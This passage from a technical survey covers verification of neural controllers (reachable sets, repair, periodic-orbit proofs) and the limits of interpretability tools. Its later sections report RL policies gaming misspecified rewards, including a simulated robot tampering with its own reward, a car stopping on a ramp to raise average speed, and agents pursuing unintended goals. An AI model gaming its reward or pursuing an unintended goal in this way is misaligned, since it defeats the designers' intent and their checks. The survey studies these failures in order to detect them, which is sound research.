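The second test used a lunar rover that drives among obstacles with its headlights off to save energy. In the dark, its possible position error grows by 0.1 metres a second in each direction. Lin and colleagues compared a classical controller with a network trained to imitate it. Bounding the network's outputs took about 30 minutes, and computing the safety values took 20 seconds. The network had a larger unsafe set, partly because it imitated the classical controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands were loose.

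The classical controller was also simulated 10,000 times from every grid state, with random position errors. These simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found, even though their results had stopped changing after about a thousand runs per state and so might have looked complete. They probably missed these states because random errors tend to cancel, whereas a collision may require several seconds of errors in a harmful direction. For this controller, loose command bounds did not affect the calculation, which also produced specific error sequences that end in a collision.

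Lin and colleagues then used the results to decide when the headlights should come on. For each state, they calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before it might enter a state from which it is unsafe even with perfect vision. With this schedule, the rover avoided the earlier collisions. The network needed light slightly sooner than the classical controller.

NNV is a tool that propagates sets instead of using a grid. In a simpler version of the problem with a single obstacle, its unsafe sets were 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. This gap widened with the horizon because of the wrapping effect. NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under half a minute on a graphics processor.

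### Repairing a controller with its reachable sets

Reachability analysis can also guide changes to a controller that fails the proof. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a program called ReachECO. It works on controllers that consist of small lookup tables, which training can adjust much like a network's weights. Such a controller divides the state space into cells and issues one constant command in each. The program therefore needs no bounds on a network, and the slack comes only from the plant's motion and the boxes. It works as follows:

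1. It moves boxes of states forward, splits them at the borders between cells, and encloses all the motion between two commands.
2. If a box might enter the forbidden region, it looks for a different command in that cell that keeps the box safe.
3. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier. The program goes back one step and looks for a command that leaves a safe way to continue.
4. It combines the changes so that each cell still has a single command, stays as close to the original controller as it can, and checks everything again.

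While searching, it also records the losing set, the states from which failure is already certain. For a car with cruise control closing in on the car ahead, the exact limit is known, and it resembles the pendulum's. The car can avoid a collision only if

distance > (closing speed)² / (2 × maximum braking)

The table shows the three tasks that Kresse and colleagues tested.

| Task | State variables | Test runs that failed before repair | Time for repair and proof |
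|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: no collision | 2 | 12 to 33%, five controllers | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking: slow down near the dock | 4 | 0%, 0% and 24%, three controllers | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car: avoid two obstacles | 4 | None in 1,000 | 42 s |

ReachECO certified all these controllers. Only one, a docking controller, needed no repair. The time for cruise control is for a run in which the program had to find the losing set itself and considered only full braking as a repair. The changes were mostly near the edge of the losing set, where a late reaction matters most. They also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, because collisions carried a heavy penalty.

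Further training was a less reliable way to prevent collisions. The researchers took an ordinary network for the same task and trained it further with a reward for keeping its distance. They did this five times, and none of the resulting controllers avoided every collision in tests.

The docking controller that failed in 24 percent of test runs needed new commands in only 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Average performance over the state space would hardly reveal such a small fault, but the program found it by following the boxes, because the trajectories passed through those cells.

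### False alarms

The original car controller completed all 1,000 test runs without touching an obstacle, yet its computed sets overlapped the forbidden region after three steps. ReachECO removed the overlap by changing 39 cells, some of which test runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the overlap came from a rare failure or only from states that the car can't reach. The 1,000 successful runs don't rule out a rare failure, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

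The difference matters little for repair when the changes are this small, but a great deal for predicting failures. To predict them, an engineer would have to look for a real failure by simulation, as after a failed Lyapunov proof.

Exact reachable sets produce no false alarms. Zhang and Xu compute them for controllers with memory by using hybrid zonotopes, in which some of the multipliers can only be −1 or 1. Each rectified linear unit that might be on or off adds one such multiplier. To save time, the user can limit the number of these multipliers, and the program then approximates the remaining units, starting with those where the error is smallest.

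The test system has two carts connected by springs, with four state variables. A network with eight memory units pushes the carts towards their resting positions. Over five time points a tenth of a second apart, at most nine units could switch, so nine multipliers gave exact sets. With only two multipliers, the sets were visibly larger. A five-step backward set gave the starting states that lead into a small forbidden region. But nine multipliers already allow 512 combinations, and wider starting sets or longer runs would add more combinations.

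### Horizon, model and size

A reachable set covers only the period the program has computed. The rover's proof covers 5 seconds and the aircraft's covers 20. An 8-second analysis, as long as Song and colleagues' training episodes, might have missed the slow drift in their peg-pressing policies.

There are two ways to extend a proof to all future time. If every state in the new set already lies in the previous one, later steps can't reach any new states. This happened in all the cruise-control proofs. Otherwise, a Lyapunov function can complete the proof. For the pendulum, no state in the region where the certificate's V is below 0.0125 has an angle beyond 0.1. Once the whole zonotope lies in that region, the rod can never hit the wall.

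Like a stability certificate, the proof depends on the plant model. If the pendulum's coefficient of gravity could be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, the rates after one step would range from −0.048 to 0.066 instead of −0.04 to 0.06. Zhang and Xu replace the carts' equations of motion with a second trained network, so their reachable sets are exact only for that network.

The most serious limit on reachability analysis is the size of the system. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three state variables and a trillion for six. Methods based on boxes or zonotopes avoid the grid but have to split their sets or accept looser bounds. Manganaris and colleagues report that early methods for neural controllers often had large over-approximation errors, and Xu and colleagues still describe the use of such methods for large systems and long horizons as limited.

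Camera input also makes reachability analysis harder because there is usually no equation that gives the image for each state. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the camera and the estimating network with a bounded error, which works when the network's output is a position or a heading. Kim and Choi's robot-arm policies turn images directly into torques, so there is no position estimate whose error could be bounded.

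## Periodic orbits and other bad trajectories hidden by a high average return

Reachability and Lyapunov proofs show that no trajectory from a given set goes wrong. A computer can also prove that a controller has a particular bad trajectory, and one is enough to refute the claim that the machine always settles. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) gives such proofs for controllers with a high average return.

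They looked for two kinds of bad trajectory, persistent periodic orbits and persistent solutions. A periodic orbit returns to its starting state and repeats forever. The orbit is persistent if it never comes within a chosen distance of the desired equilibrium. A persistent solution keeps that distance for a whole episode, whether or not it repeats, and may still settle after the episode ends.

The average return can hide either kind, as it hid the drift and oscillation of Song and colleagues' peg-pressing policies.

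### Searching for the worst start

The main test system was a standard benchmark, a pendulum with a weak motor. With time in seconds, its equation is

angle acceleration = 15 × sin(angle) + 3 × command, with the command between −2 and 2

The motor can hold the rod still only within 24 degrees of vertical, so it has to swing a hanging rod back and forth to get it upright. An episode has 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. The reward at each step is −(angle² + 0.1 × rate² + 0.001 × command²), so the best possible return is zero.

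An evolutionary search looked for starting states that made the accumulated penalty as large as possible. For the pendulum, the penalty is the negative of the reward. For each bad trajectory it found, the program used Newton's method to adjust a stretch of the trajectory until its end nearly met its beginning. It then tried to prove that an exact periodic orbit lies nearby.

### Proving that an orbit exists

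Simulation alone can't settle the matter, because rounding errors could make a trajectory seem to repeat when it is slowly approaching the equilibrium. The proof turns the orbit into a system of equations. Let g be the function that advances the state by one step. An orbit of m states satisfies

x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁), …, x₀ = g(xₘ₋₁)

If the rod spins, the last equation allows for a full turn. Moving everything to one side gives G(X) = 0, where X lists all m states. The proof then runs as follows:

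1. Take the approximate orbit X̄ and a matrix A that approximately inverts the derivative of G there.
2. Define T(X) = X − A × G(X). If A is invertible, T leaves X unchanged exactly when G(X) = 0, so an orbit is a fixed point of T.
3. Compute upper bounds on three quantities: Y, the distance T moves X̄; Z₀, the error in the approximate inverse; and Z₂, the most that A times the derivative of G can change within a distance r* of X̄.
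4. If Z₀ + Z₂ is below 1, T is a contraction near X̄, which means that it brings any two points closer together. If Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) is also at most r*, T maps a small ball around X̄ into itself.
5. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the ball contains exactly one fixed point, which is the exact orbit.

The same argument proves that 2 has a square root near 1.414. With G(x) = x² − 2 and A = 0.3536, Y is 0.000214, Z₀ is 0.00002, and Z₂ is 0.0071 for r* = 0.01. The quotient in step 4 is about 0.00022, so an exact solution lies within that distance of 1.414.

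The program computes the bounds with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval certain to contain the exact value. It stops with an error if an interval touches a kink in the network or a limit on the command.

For persistent solutions, the program runs the simulator on intervals. The wrapping effect widens the intervals, so one 1,000-step trajectory needed numbers with 163 binary digits, about three times the usual precision. The orbit proof is less affected because each of its equations covers a single step.

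The theorem proves that an orbit exists, but not that it attracts nearby trajectories. Cyranka and colleagues argue that their orbits must be stable because the search found them in simulation, and their plots show many trajectories drawn into orbits. But Newton's method can also converge to an unstable orbit, and one of their plots shows a trajectory that follows an unstable orbit for a while before settling upright. The evidence that a particular orbit attracts the rod therefore comes from simulation.

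### The same average, different dynamics

One of the controllers was a short formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021:

command = −7.08 × sin(angle) − (13.39 × sin(angle) + 3.12 × rate)/cos(angle) + 0.27

Cyranka and colleagues compared it with a deep network they trained by reinforcement learning, and with a small network and a formula they derived from the deep one. They also changed how the simulator advances the pendulum. The benchmark uses a semi-implicit scheme, which updates the rate first and then uses the new rate to update the angle. The explicit scheme, Euler's method, updates the angle with the old rate. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

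| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (standard) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Derived formula | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |

In the standard simulator, the published formula and the deep network perform almost equally well. Under the explicit scheme, the network does slightly better and the formula does far worse. Halving the step has less effect than it appears to in the table. Even the deep network's losses double, apparently because an episode of the same duration has twice as many steps, and at this step size the formula's −318 is only slightly worse than the network's −298.

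The formula provably has a periodic orbit under the explicit scheme with the standard time step. Every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds, the rod makes a full turn and passes through upright without stopping. Each step lowers the return by at least 0.64, so it falls without limit as the episode gets longer. The search found no stable orbit for the deep network on this task.

Eigenvalues would not have revealed the orbit. Near upright, the formula's gains are about −20.5 for the angle and −3.1 for the rate, which gives eigenvalues of −4.7 ± 5.0i. Small deviations die away, under the explicit scheme too, and the only visible fault is a steady lean of about one degree, caused by the constant 0.27. The orbit lies far from upright, where the formula behaves differently. The rate term brakes the rod above the horizontal, where the cosine is positive, but pushes it along below the horizontal, where the cosine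 is negative. This push helps to swing the rod up, but it can also keep the rod spinning forever if it restores the speed that the braking removed.

Relevance scores could add little here, because the formula already shows exactly how each input affects each command. To find the orbit, one has to combine the formula with the pendulum's equation of motion and trace the resulting trajectory.

In the standard simulator, the worst 1,000-step return the search found was −874 for the published formula and −426 for the deep network. Some of the derived formulas' bad trajectories are less alarming than a periodic orbit. Many start with the rod hanging almost exactly straight down and take about ten seconds to get it upright, a delay that a small push would shorten. The worst return, −9,869.6, is 1,000 times −π², the reward per step for a rod that hangs motionless.

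A simpler derived formula failed by leaving the rod at an angle of about 2.73 radians, some 24 degrees from hanging straight down, for all 50 seconds of a run. At this angle, the motor's full torque exactly balances gravity, so the motor was probably pushing upwards at its limit and unable to lift the rod any further, as in the leaning equilibria of the small pendulum.

### A runaway cart and a small wobble

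The second task was to swing up a pole on a cart. The reward was the cosine of the pole's angle, and the episode ended if the cart left its track. For the search, Cyranka and colleagues added the squared velocities of the cart and the pole to the penalty and let the cart move past the end of the track.

This exposed a failure that the pole's angle alone would not have shown. Under a changed integration scheme, a derived formula held the pole almost upright while the cart moved away faster and faster. Its accumulated penalty over 2,000 steps was 37,746, compared with −306 for the deep network's worst trajectory (negative penalties are good). In the training simulator, the formula had an average return of 334 and the network 383, out of a possible 500.

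The search also found a bad trajectory for the deep network. With the semi-implicit scheme and half the usual step, the network's average return was 761 out of a possible 1,000, but one start led to an accumulated penalty of about 396,000. Cyranka and colleagues could not prove this figure because the intervals grew too wide in such a large network.

They proved that the deep network has periodic orbits, and they believe this is the first such proof for a deep controller. To make the proofs work, they treated the step size as another unknown, so each proof holds for a step size within 2 percent of the intended one.

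| Scheme | Step | Steps in the orbit | Duration | Largest pole angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.0098 s | 74 | 0.73 s | 0.061 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.0098 s | 69 | 0.68 s | 0.052 |
| Explicit | 0.0050 s | 141 | 0.70 s | 0.058 |
| Semi-implicit | 0.0049 s | 138 | 0.68 s | 0.053 |

(The paper prints the last two steps as ten times smaller, which contradicts its own theorem and looks like a misprint.) The pole wobbles by 3 to 3.5 degrees to either side. The cosine of its angle stays above 0.998, so the wobble reduces the reward by less than 0.2 percent, too little to notice in the return.

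### Does the time step create the orbits?

A simulator only approximates continuous motion, so an orbit might exist in the simulator and nowhere else. This does happen. Simulate the small pendulum, with its original policy, by the explicit scheme with a step of one time unit. From an angle of 0.1 at rest, the states are

(0.1, 0), (0.1, −0.1), (0, −0.1), (−0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1), (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0)

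and the cycle repeats forever. The continuous pendulum settles from the same start, even if the motor holds each command for a whole time unit. The simulated orbit also disappears with any shorter step.

Shortening the step is therefore a useful test, and the published formula's orbits still appear at shorter steps. Under the explicit scheme, their duration rises from 1.40 seconds at the standard step to 1.84 at a step of 0.001. Under the semi-implicit scheme, it falls from 2.02 seconds at a step of 0.01 to 1.87 at 0.001. Both schemes become more accurate as the step shrinks, and both durations approach about 1.85 seconds. This is good evidence that the continuous pendulum has such an orbit and that the orbit is missing from the standard simulator because its step is too coarse. The deep network's wobble also keeps nearly the same duration and size when the step is halved.

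However, shortening the simulator's step also makes the controller react faster, because the simulator computes a new command at every step. At a step of 0.001 seconds, the formula issues 1,000 commands a second instead of 20. Cyranka and colleagues did not test an accurately simulated pendulum that still receives 20 commands a second, which would be closer to a real machine. Their proofs also cover only the simulator's steps, not continuous motion.

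Some orbits occur even without a change of simulator. One derived formula, with an average return of −207, had several proved orbits of 35 to 38 steps in the simulator used to tune it.

An orbit that exists only under the explicit scheme can still be informative. In this scheme, a command affects the angle one step later than in the semi-implicit one, which is similar to adding a small delay to the loop. A real motor and sensor could easily differ from the simulator by that much, so a controller that starts spinning after such a change has little robustness.

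### Readable substitutes for a network

Many researchers explain a network by replacing it with a surrogate, a simpler controller that people can read. To build one, Cyranka and colleagues first fitted a formula to the deep network's commands in recorded states, but its average return was only −1,061. They then tuned the formula's constants for return, which raised it to −165. Because this tuning doesn't keep the formula close to the network's commands, it improves the controller without necessarily improving the explanation.

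An engineer who studied the tuned formula instead of the network would reach wrong conclusions about the network. The formula has orbits under the explicit scheme, while the network's average return hardly changes. A surrogate could also settle when the network doesn't. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but they tested only one deep network and a few simpler controllers per task, too few to establish a general rule.

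Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, observed a similar difference when they fitted a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, to a network that balances a pole on a cart. The reward was 1 for every step on which the pole stayed within 0.2095 radians of upright, and both controllers earned the maximum of 1,000. But the network held the pole nearly still, while the tree kept it swinging between two angles and rapidly switched the direction of the force. A tree applies a constant force in each region of states, so it can't reduce the force smoothly to zero near upright. Al-Tamari and Kadour present the bounded swing as mathematically proved, but their evidence is 50 simulated episodes. Their figure of about 0.5 radians for the swing also can't be right, because an episode ends at 0.2095.

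*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), a method for continuous commands, produces more flexible rules. It divides the states along weighted sums of the inputs, such as angle + 0.5 × rate, and fits a linear formula for the command in each region. It then merges similar neighbouring regions. To limit drift, it runs the rules in the environment, finds states where their commands differ strongly from the network's, and adds the network's commands in those states to the training data.

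They ran each set of rules for 1,000 episodes on nine tasks and compared its return with the network's. They also measured the average error in the commands, and note that a smaller error doesn't always mean a higher return because small deviations add up over time. This tests closed-loop performance, but they report no search for orbits, no stability margins and no change of integration scheme. They plan to combine the rules with models of the environment for verification. The linear formulas would help because each one directly gives the feedback gains in its region. But the command can jump where two regions meet, and an analysis would have to include those jumps.

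ORCAID's rules have exposed some weaknesses in the networks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored a rule, for instance by reversing the sign of a joint angle in its condition, and let the mirrored rule override the network in the mirrored states. This raised the return in several tasks, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the symmetry of the body it controlled. Because they still measured return, this test could also miss an oscillation that reduces reward only slightly.

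Other recent surrogates have been tested in similar ways. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares decision trees by their average return over 25 trials. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) reports that a readable policy cut a wind farm's imbalance costs by 82 percent, while the original network cut them by 93 percent.

A periodic orbit is usually the goal in a walking or running robot. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) finds that policies with memory settle into cycles and return to them after a disturbance, and links this to their robustness. An engineer therefore has to know which repeated motion the designer wanted before calling an orbit a failure.

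In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) analysed the cycle of a trained HalfCheetah runner. They grouped 5,000 recorded states into ten phases, the number that made the next phase easiest to predict. The robot followed either a short cycle of six phases or a long one of all ten. The two cycles split after a take-off phase, and the robot followed each about equally often from there. Before the long cycle, the torques depended more strongly on how fast the body was pitching.

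The phases describe the closed loop, because they come from the robot's actual motion. To explain the commands, Yasui and colleagues then fitted a separate surrogate for each phase, a model that adds up one contribution per input. These surrogates accounted for 61 to 90 percent of the variation in the torques. The fit was worst when the front leg hit the ground, where a wrong torque could easily make the robot stumble. Yasui and colleagues argue that an explanation need not reproduce the torques exactly, which is reasonable if the aim is to see which inputs matter. But they did not report running the robot on the surrogates, so it is unknown whether the robot would stay upright under the simplified controller.

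*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) trains a surrogate that needs less computation than the original controller, along with a Lyapunov function as evidence that the surrogate's own closed loop is stable. The training aims to make this loop settle close to its target, even where the original controller is not perfectly stabilising.

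## Wrong inputs and wrong goals: what a stability proof leaves out

Control analysis checks whether a modelled system has a stated property, such as settling or staying out of a forbidden region. A policy can pass this check and still rely on an accidental cue or pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Two changes to the pendulum's policy show how.

The first version also receives the motor temperature, scaled so that it always equals the angle in the training simulator:

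command = −(0.8 × angle + 1.2 × temperature + angular rate)

In that simulator, the commands are the same as the original policy's, so the Lyapunov function still proves that the rod settles. If the temperature stays at zero on a cold day, only an angle gain of 0.8 remains, which is too weak to overcome gravity, and the rod falls. Gradient times input exposes the cue, assigning −0.36 to the temperature and only −0.24 to the angle when the angle is 0.3 and the rate is 0.1. Control analysis would also expose it, but only if the engineer let the temperature vary independently in the model.

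The second version adds a constant:

command = −(2 × angle + angular rate) + 0.5

The rod now comes to rest leaning by half a radian. The feedback gains and eigenvalues are unchanged, and the old Lyapunov function, recentred on the new equilibrium, proves that the rod will converge there if it starts from rest at an angle between about 0.26 and 0.74 radians. Integrated gradients with the upright baseline give the same scores, because the constant cancels when the method subtracts the baseline command. The engineer can find the mistake by calculating the equilibrium and comparing it with the target, but this is harder when the goal isn't a single state.

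### Rewards that describe the wrong task

Rewarding the pendulum only for stillness, as in the earlier example, is reward misspecification. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In one environment, a policy sets the acceleration of a car merging onto a highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and never merged.

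A made-up example shows why standing still can score better than merging. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, and another car would slow everyone to 18 by merging. The average speed of all 21 cars is then 18 if the car merges and about 19 if it stands still forever.

A stationary car doesn't oscillate or hit anything, so it would pass most checks of its motion. Relevance scores might not help either, since the speeds and positions of nearby cars matter both for merging and for staying out of the way.

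The true reward fell under five of the nine flawed rewards as the networks became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size. The fifth case was an insulin-dosing policy whose reward counted the patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

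*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes examples from a simulated humanoid robot. After Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation, the waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. This policy's training statistics looked better than those of the corrected policy. Its reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected policy, and it fell in 2.8 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent.

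The robot also crept forward whenever the command was to stand still. At a speed of v metres a second, its reward for standing still was

exp(−v²/0.25)

This reward is still 85 percent of its maximum at 0.2 metres a second. More importantly, its slope is zero at v = 0, so a very small drift barely reduces it. If stepping forward makes balancing easier by an amount proportional to v, the best speed is above zero, however small the benefit. Bora added a penalty proportional to the speed, which has a nonzero slope at zero and can outweigh the benefit. The drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres a second.

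In a third task, the robot had to lift one leg. It kept both feet on the ground, so it never fell. The hip missed its target by 59 degrees, but the average error over all joints and the whole motion was only about 4 degrees, so the training program kept raising the target as if the robot were succeeding. Control analysis could check for all three faults, but only after someone had written requirements that ruled them out.

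A policy can also learn to change the reward instead of earning it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot could tamper with its reward while inside a certain region. Random movements rarely revealed this, but TD3, a standard learning algorithm for continuous commands, consistently found it once an episode's target lay inside the region.

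### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a correct reward may be consistent with several goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes policies that do well in training but competently pursue an unintended goal in a new situation, although they have the abilities the intended goal requires. A policy that breaks down in a new situation doesn't count as a case of goal misgeneralization.

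One example is the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which moves through a simulated landscape using five continuous commands for moving, turning and jumping. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. The agent learned to follow the partner and to repeat the route after it had left.

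Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the new partner and did far worse than a random policy, even though its past rewards were among its inputs. It still steered around obstacles, so its movements gave no sign of a fault.

Relevance scores from training would probably have shown that the partner mattered. Because watching the partner is the quickest way to learn the order, this would have looked reassuring even if the policy was only following the partner. A policy that learns the order from the partner and one that only follows the partner behave the same as long as the partner is right. A low score for past rewards might have been a hint, but an ambiguous one, because even a policy that checks its rewards has nothing to correct while they are good.

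Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to fail, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. This agent, however, already existed and had a different purpose.

Engineers often vary the training environment at random to make robot policies more robust, but a policy trained this way may still learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found this failure in grid worlds, which are simple environments made of squares. Training methods based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, were more robust to it.

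### A robot arm that followed the camera

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that a neural controller for a real robot arm relied on an accidental cue. They further trained π0, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on two sets of demonstrations. Each set had its own camera position, object and instruction. When the arm received the second set's instruction with the camera in the first set's position, it carried out the first set's instruction.

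In such mixed situations, the arm succeeded 20 percent of the time. Its shortcut score, a human rating of how much it followed the camera position instead of the task, was 0.6. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, reduced this score to zero and raised the success rate to 75 percent.

A formula for the correlation in the training data explains the improvement. For two sets that have no camera positions or tasks in common, the normalised mutual information between position and task is

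4/(C + 4)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the positions and tasks within each set. With one position and one task per set, C is 0 and the correlation is complete. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks in each set, C is 8 and the correlation falls to a third. The formula assumes that positions and tasks are independent within each set. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success in new combinations fell to zero.

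The arm chose the wrong object, an error that a proof of stable motion would not cover. Xing and colleagues found the fault by recombining camera positions and instructions, and they call for interpretability methods that can identify such cues in large datasets. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes a change to training that discourages such visual shortcuts. It argues against permanently removing an input, because other tasks may need that input.

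### Hint pixels

The best evidence that saliency can expose an accidental cue comes from Atari video games, where the policy sees the screen and chooses from a few discrete moves. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and encoded the expert's most likely move in a few pixels at the top of the screen. For a control group, these pixels had random values. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them.

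The saliency maps did differ. Each map showed how much an agent's preferences among the moves changed as each small patch of the screen was blurred in turn. In all three games, the hint pixels stood out only for the agents that had learned to use them.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After seeing the maps, 21 students (68 percent) named the hint pixels as the cheating agent's main source of information. The number who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 11 to 18.

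This is good evidence that the maps can make a hidden dependence visible to people without training. But the researchers had planted the cue and had an agent that didn't rely on it for comparison, which an engineer usually lacks. All the students also saw the videos twice, and the second viewing alone may have changed some of their minds.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods on image classifiers in the harder case where users don't know which cue to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions, which include saliency maps, sometimes also indicated that a model used a false cue when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may detect unknown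 cues.

Saliency maps have also helped researchers find a flaw in a reward. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from the maps that their weak Ms. Pacman agents did not track the ghosts, which end the player's life. The maps did not show why, but they led the researchers to check the reward, which had no penalty for being caught.

### Claims tested by changing the game

A saliency map can suggest a wrong explanation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

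They then turned three explanations of this kind into predictions and tested them by changing the state of the game:

- In Breakout, the ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The map highlights a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. If so, the relevance should move with the gap. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, relevance on the gap weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other.
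- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score is highly relevant, which suggests that the agent uses it as a guide to its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent played worse, to different degrees, but the relevance of the score followed almost the same course as before.
- Enemies in Amidar seem to become more relevant as they approach, which suggests that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Moving them closer or further away made almost no difference to their relevance.

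None of the three explanations held up, though three from two games is a small sample. The Amidar result partly supports the saliency map, because the score did matter to the agent. But the maps were similar even when performance was quite different, so they could not show how the agent used the score.

Pong shows the same distinction more clearly. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents could no longer catch the ball. The opponent always follows the ball, so the agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's position. The maps had correctly marked the opponent as important, but viewers might assume a more sensible reason. Delfosse and colleagues discovered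 the shortcut with a different kind of policy, whose decisions people can read as rules about objects and distances.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, conclude that only altering the environment can expose such shortcuts explicitly. They tested agents on modified, mostly simplified versions of 17 games. Every type of agent did markedly worse overall, while human players adapted far better.

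### Attention during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines saliency with such tests. It adds up the relevance scores of all the pixels in each object, calls the object's share "attention", and tracks it throughout training.

In Breakout, the researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. Agents from two of the algorithms ended with about 60 percent of their attention on the bricks, and agents from the other two with about 20 percent. When the bricks changed colour, the first group's performance collapsed and the second group's hardly changed. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Before the bricks changed colour, agents from one of the brick-reliant algorithms had earned about the same return as the robust agents, so their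 weakness was visible in their attention but not in their return.

This is the strongest evidence here that relevance scores can indicate a future failure. It covers many agents, and three other saliency methods also showed the reliance on bricks. But it compares groups of agents trained with different algorithms, so it doesn't establish how well a single agent's attention predicts its robustness.

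In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents still gave that ball some attention. In later trials where they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

In a continuous control experiment, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. The policy's attention was mostly on the arm's own position and forces rather than on the camera image, probably because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more attention. This supports the researchers' explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the Breakout test because it compares two groups of trained agents instead of testing the original agents with moving buttons. The agents trained with moving buttons also performed much worse, so part of the difference in attention could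 reflect how little they had learned.

### From game moves to torques

Changing a suspected cue and rerunning the policy works just as well for continuous commands, for example with the irrelevant image points in Kim and Choi's work on robot arms.

Saliency maps are harder to transfer from games to robots. In a game, a map shows how an input affects the choice between moves, but the effect of a small change in a robot's torque depends on the plant. Changing one of a robot's measurements alone can also create an unrealistic state, whereas recolouring a brick in a game need not change anything else. Shapley values have the same problem with unrealistic states.

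Many controllers have a short list of named inputs, so a high saliency score for motor temperature is easier to notice than a few bright pixels in a game agent's saliency map. The engineer can then let the suspicious input vary independently in the plant model, as Lin and colleagues did with errors in estimated position. For the pendulum with its temperature reading stuck at zero, the eigenvalues are 0.17 and −1.17, and the positive one means that the rod falls.

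### What a policy aims at

Knowing which inputs matter does little to identify a goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents with four rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had.

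| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next move | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

People shown saliency maps did no better than chance, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants were generally overconfident across the four kinds of explanation. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) cites an earlier study in which adding saliency maps to a selection of informative game states also did not help people understand the agents' strategies.

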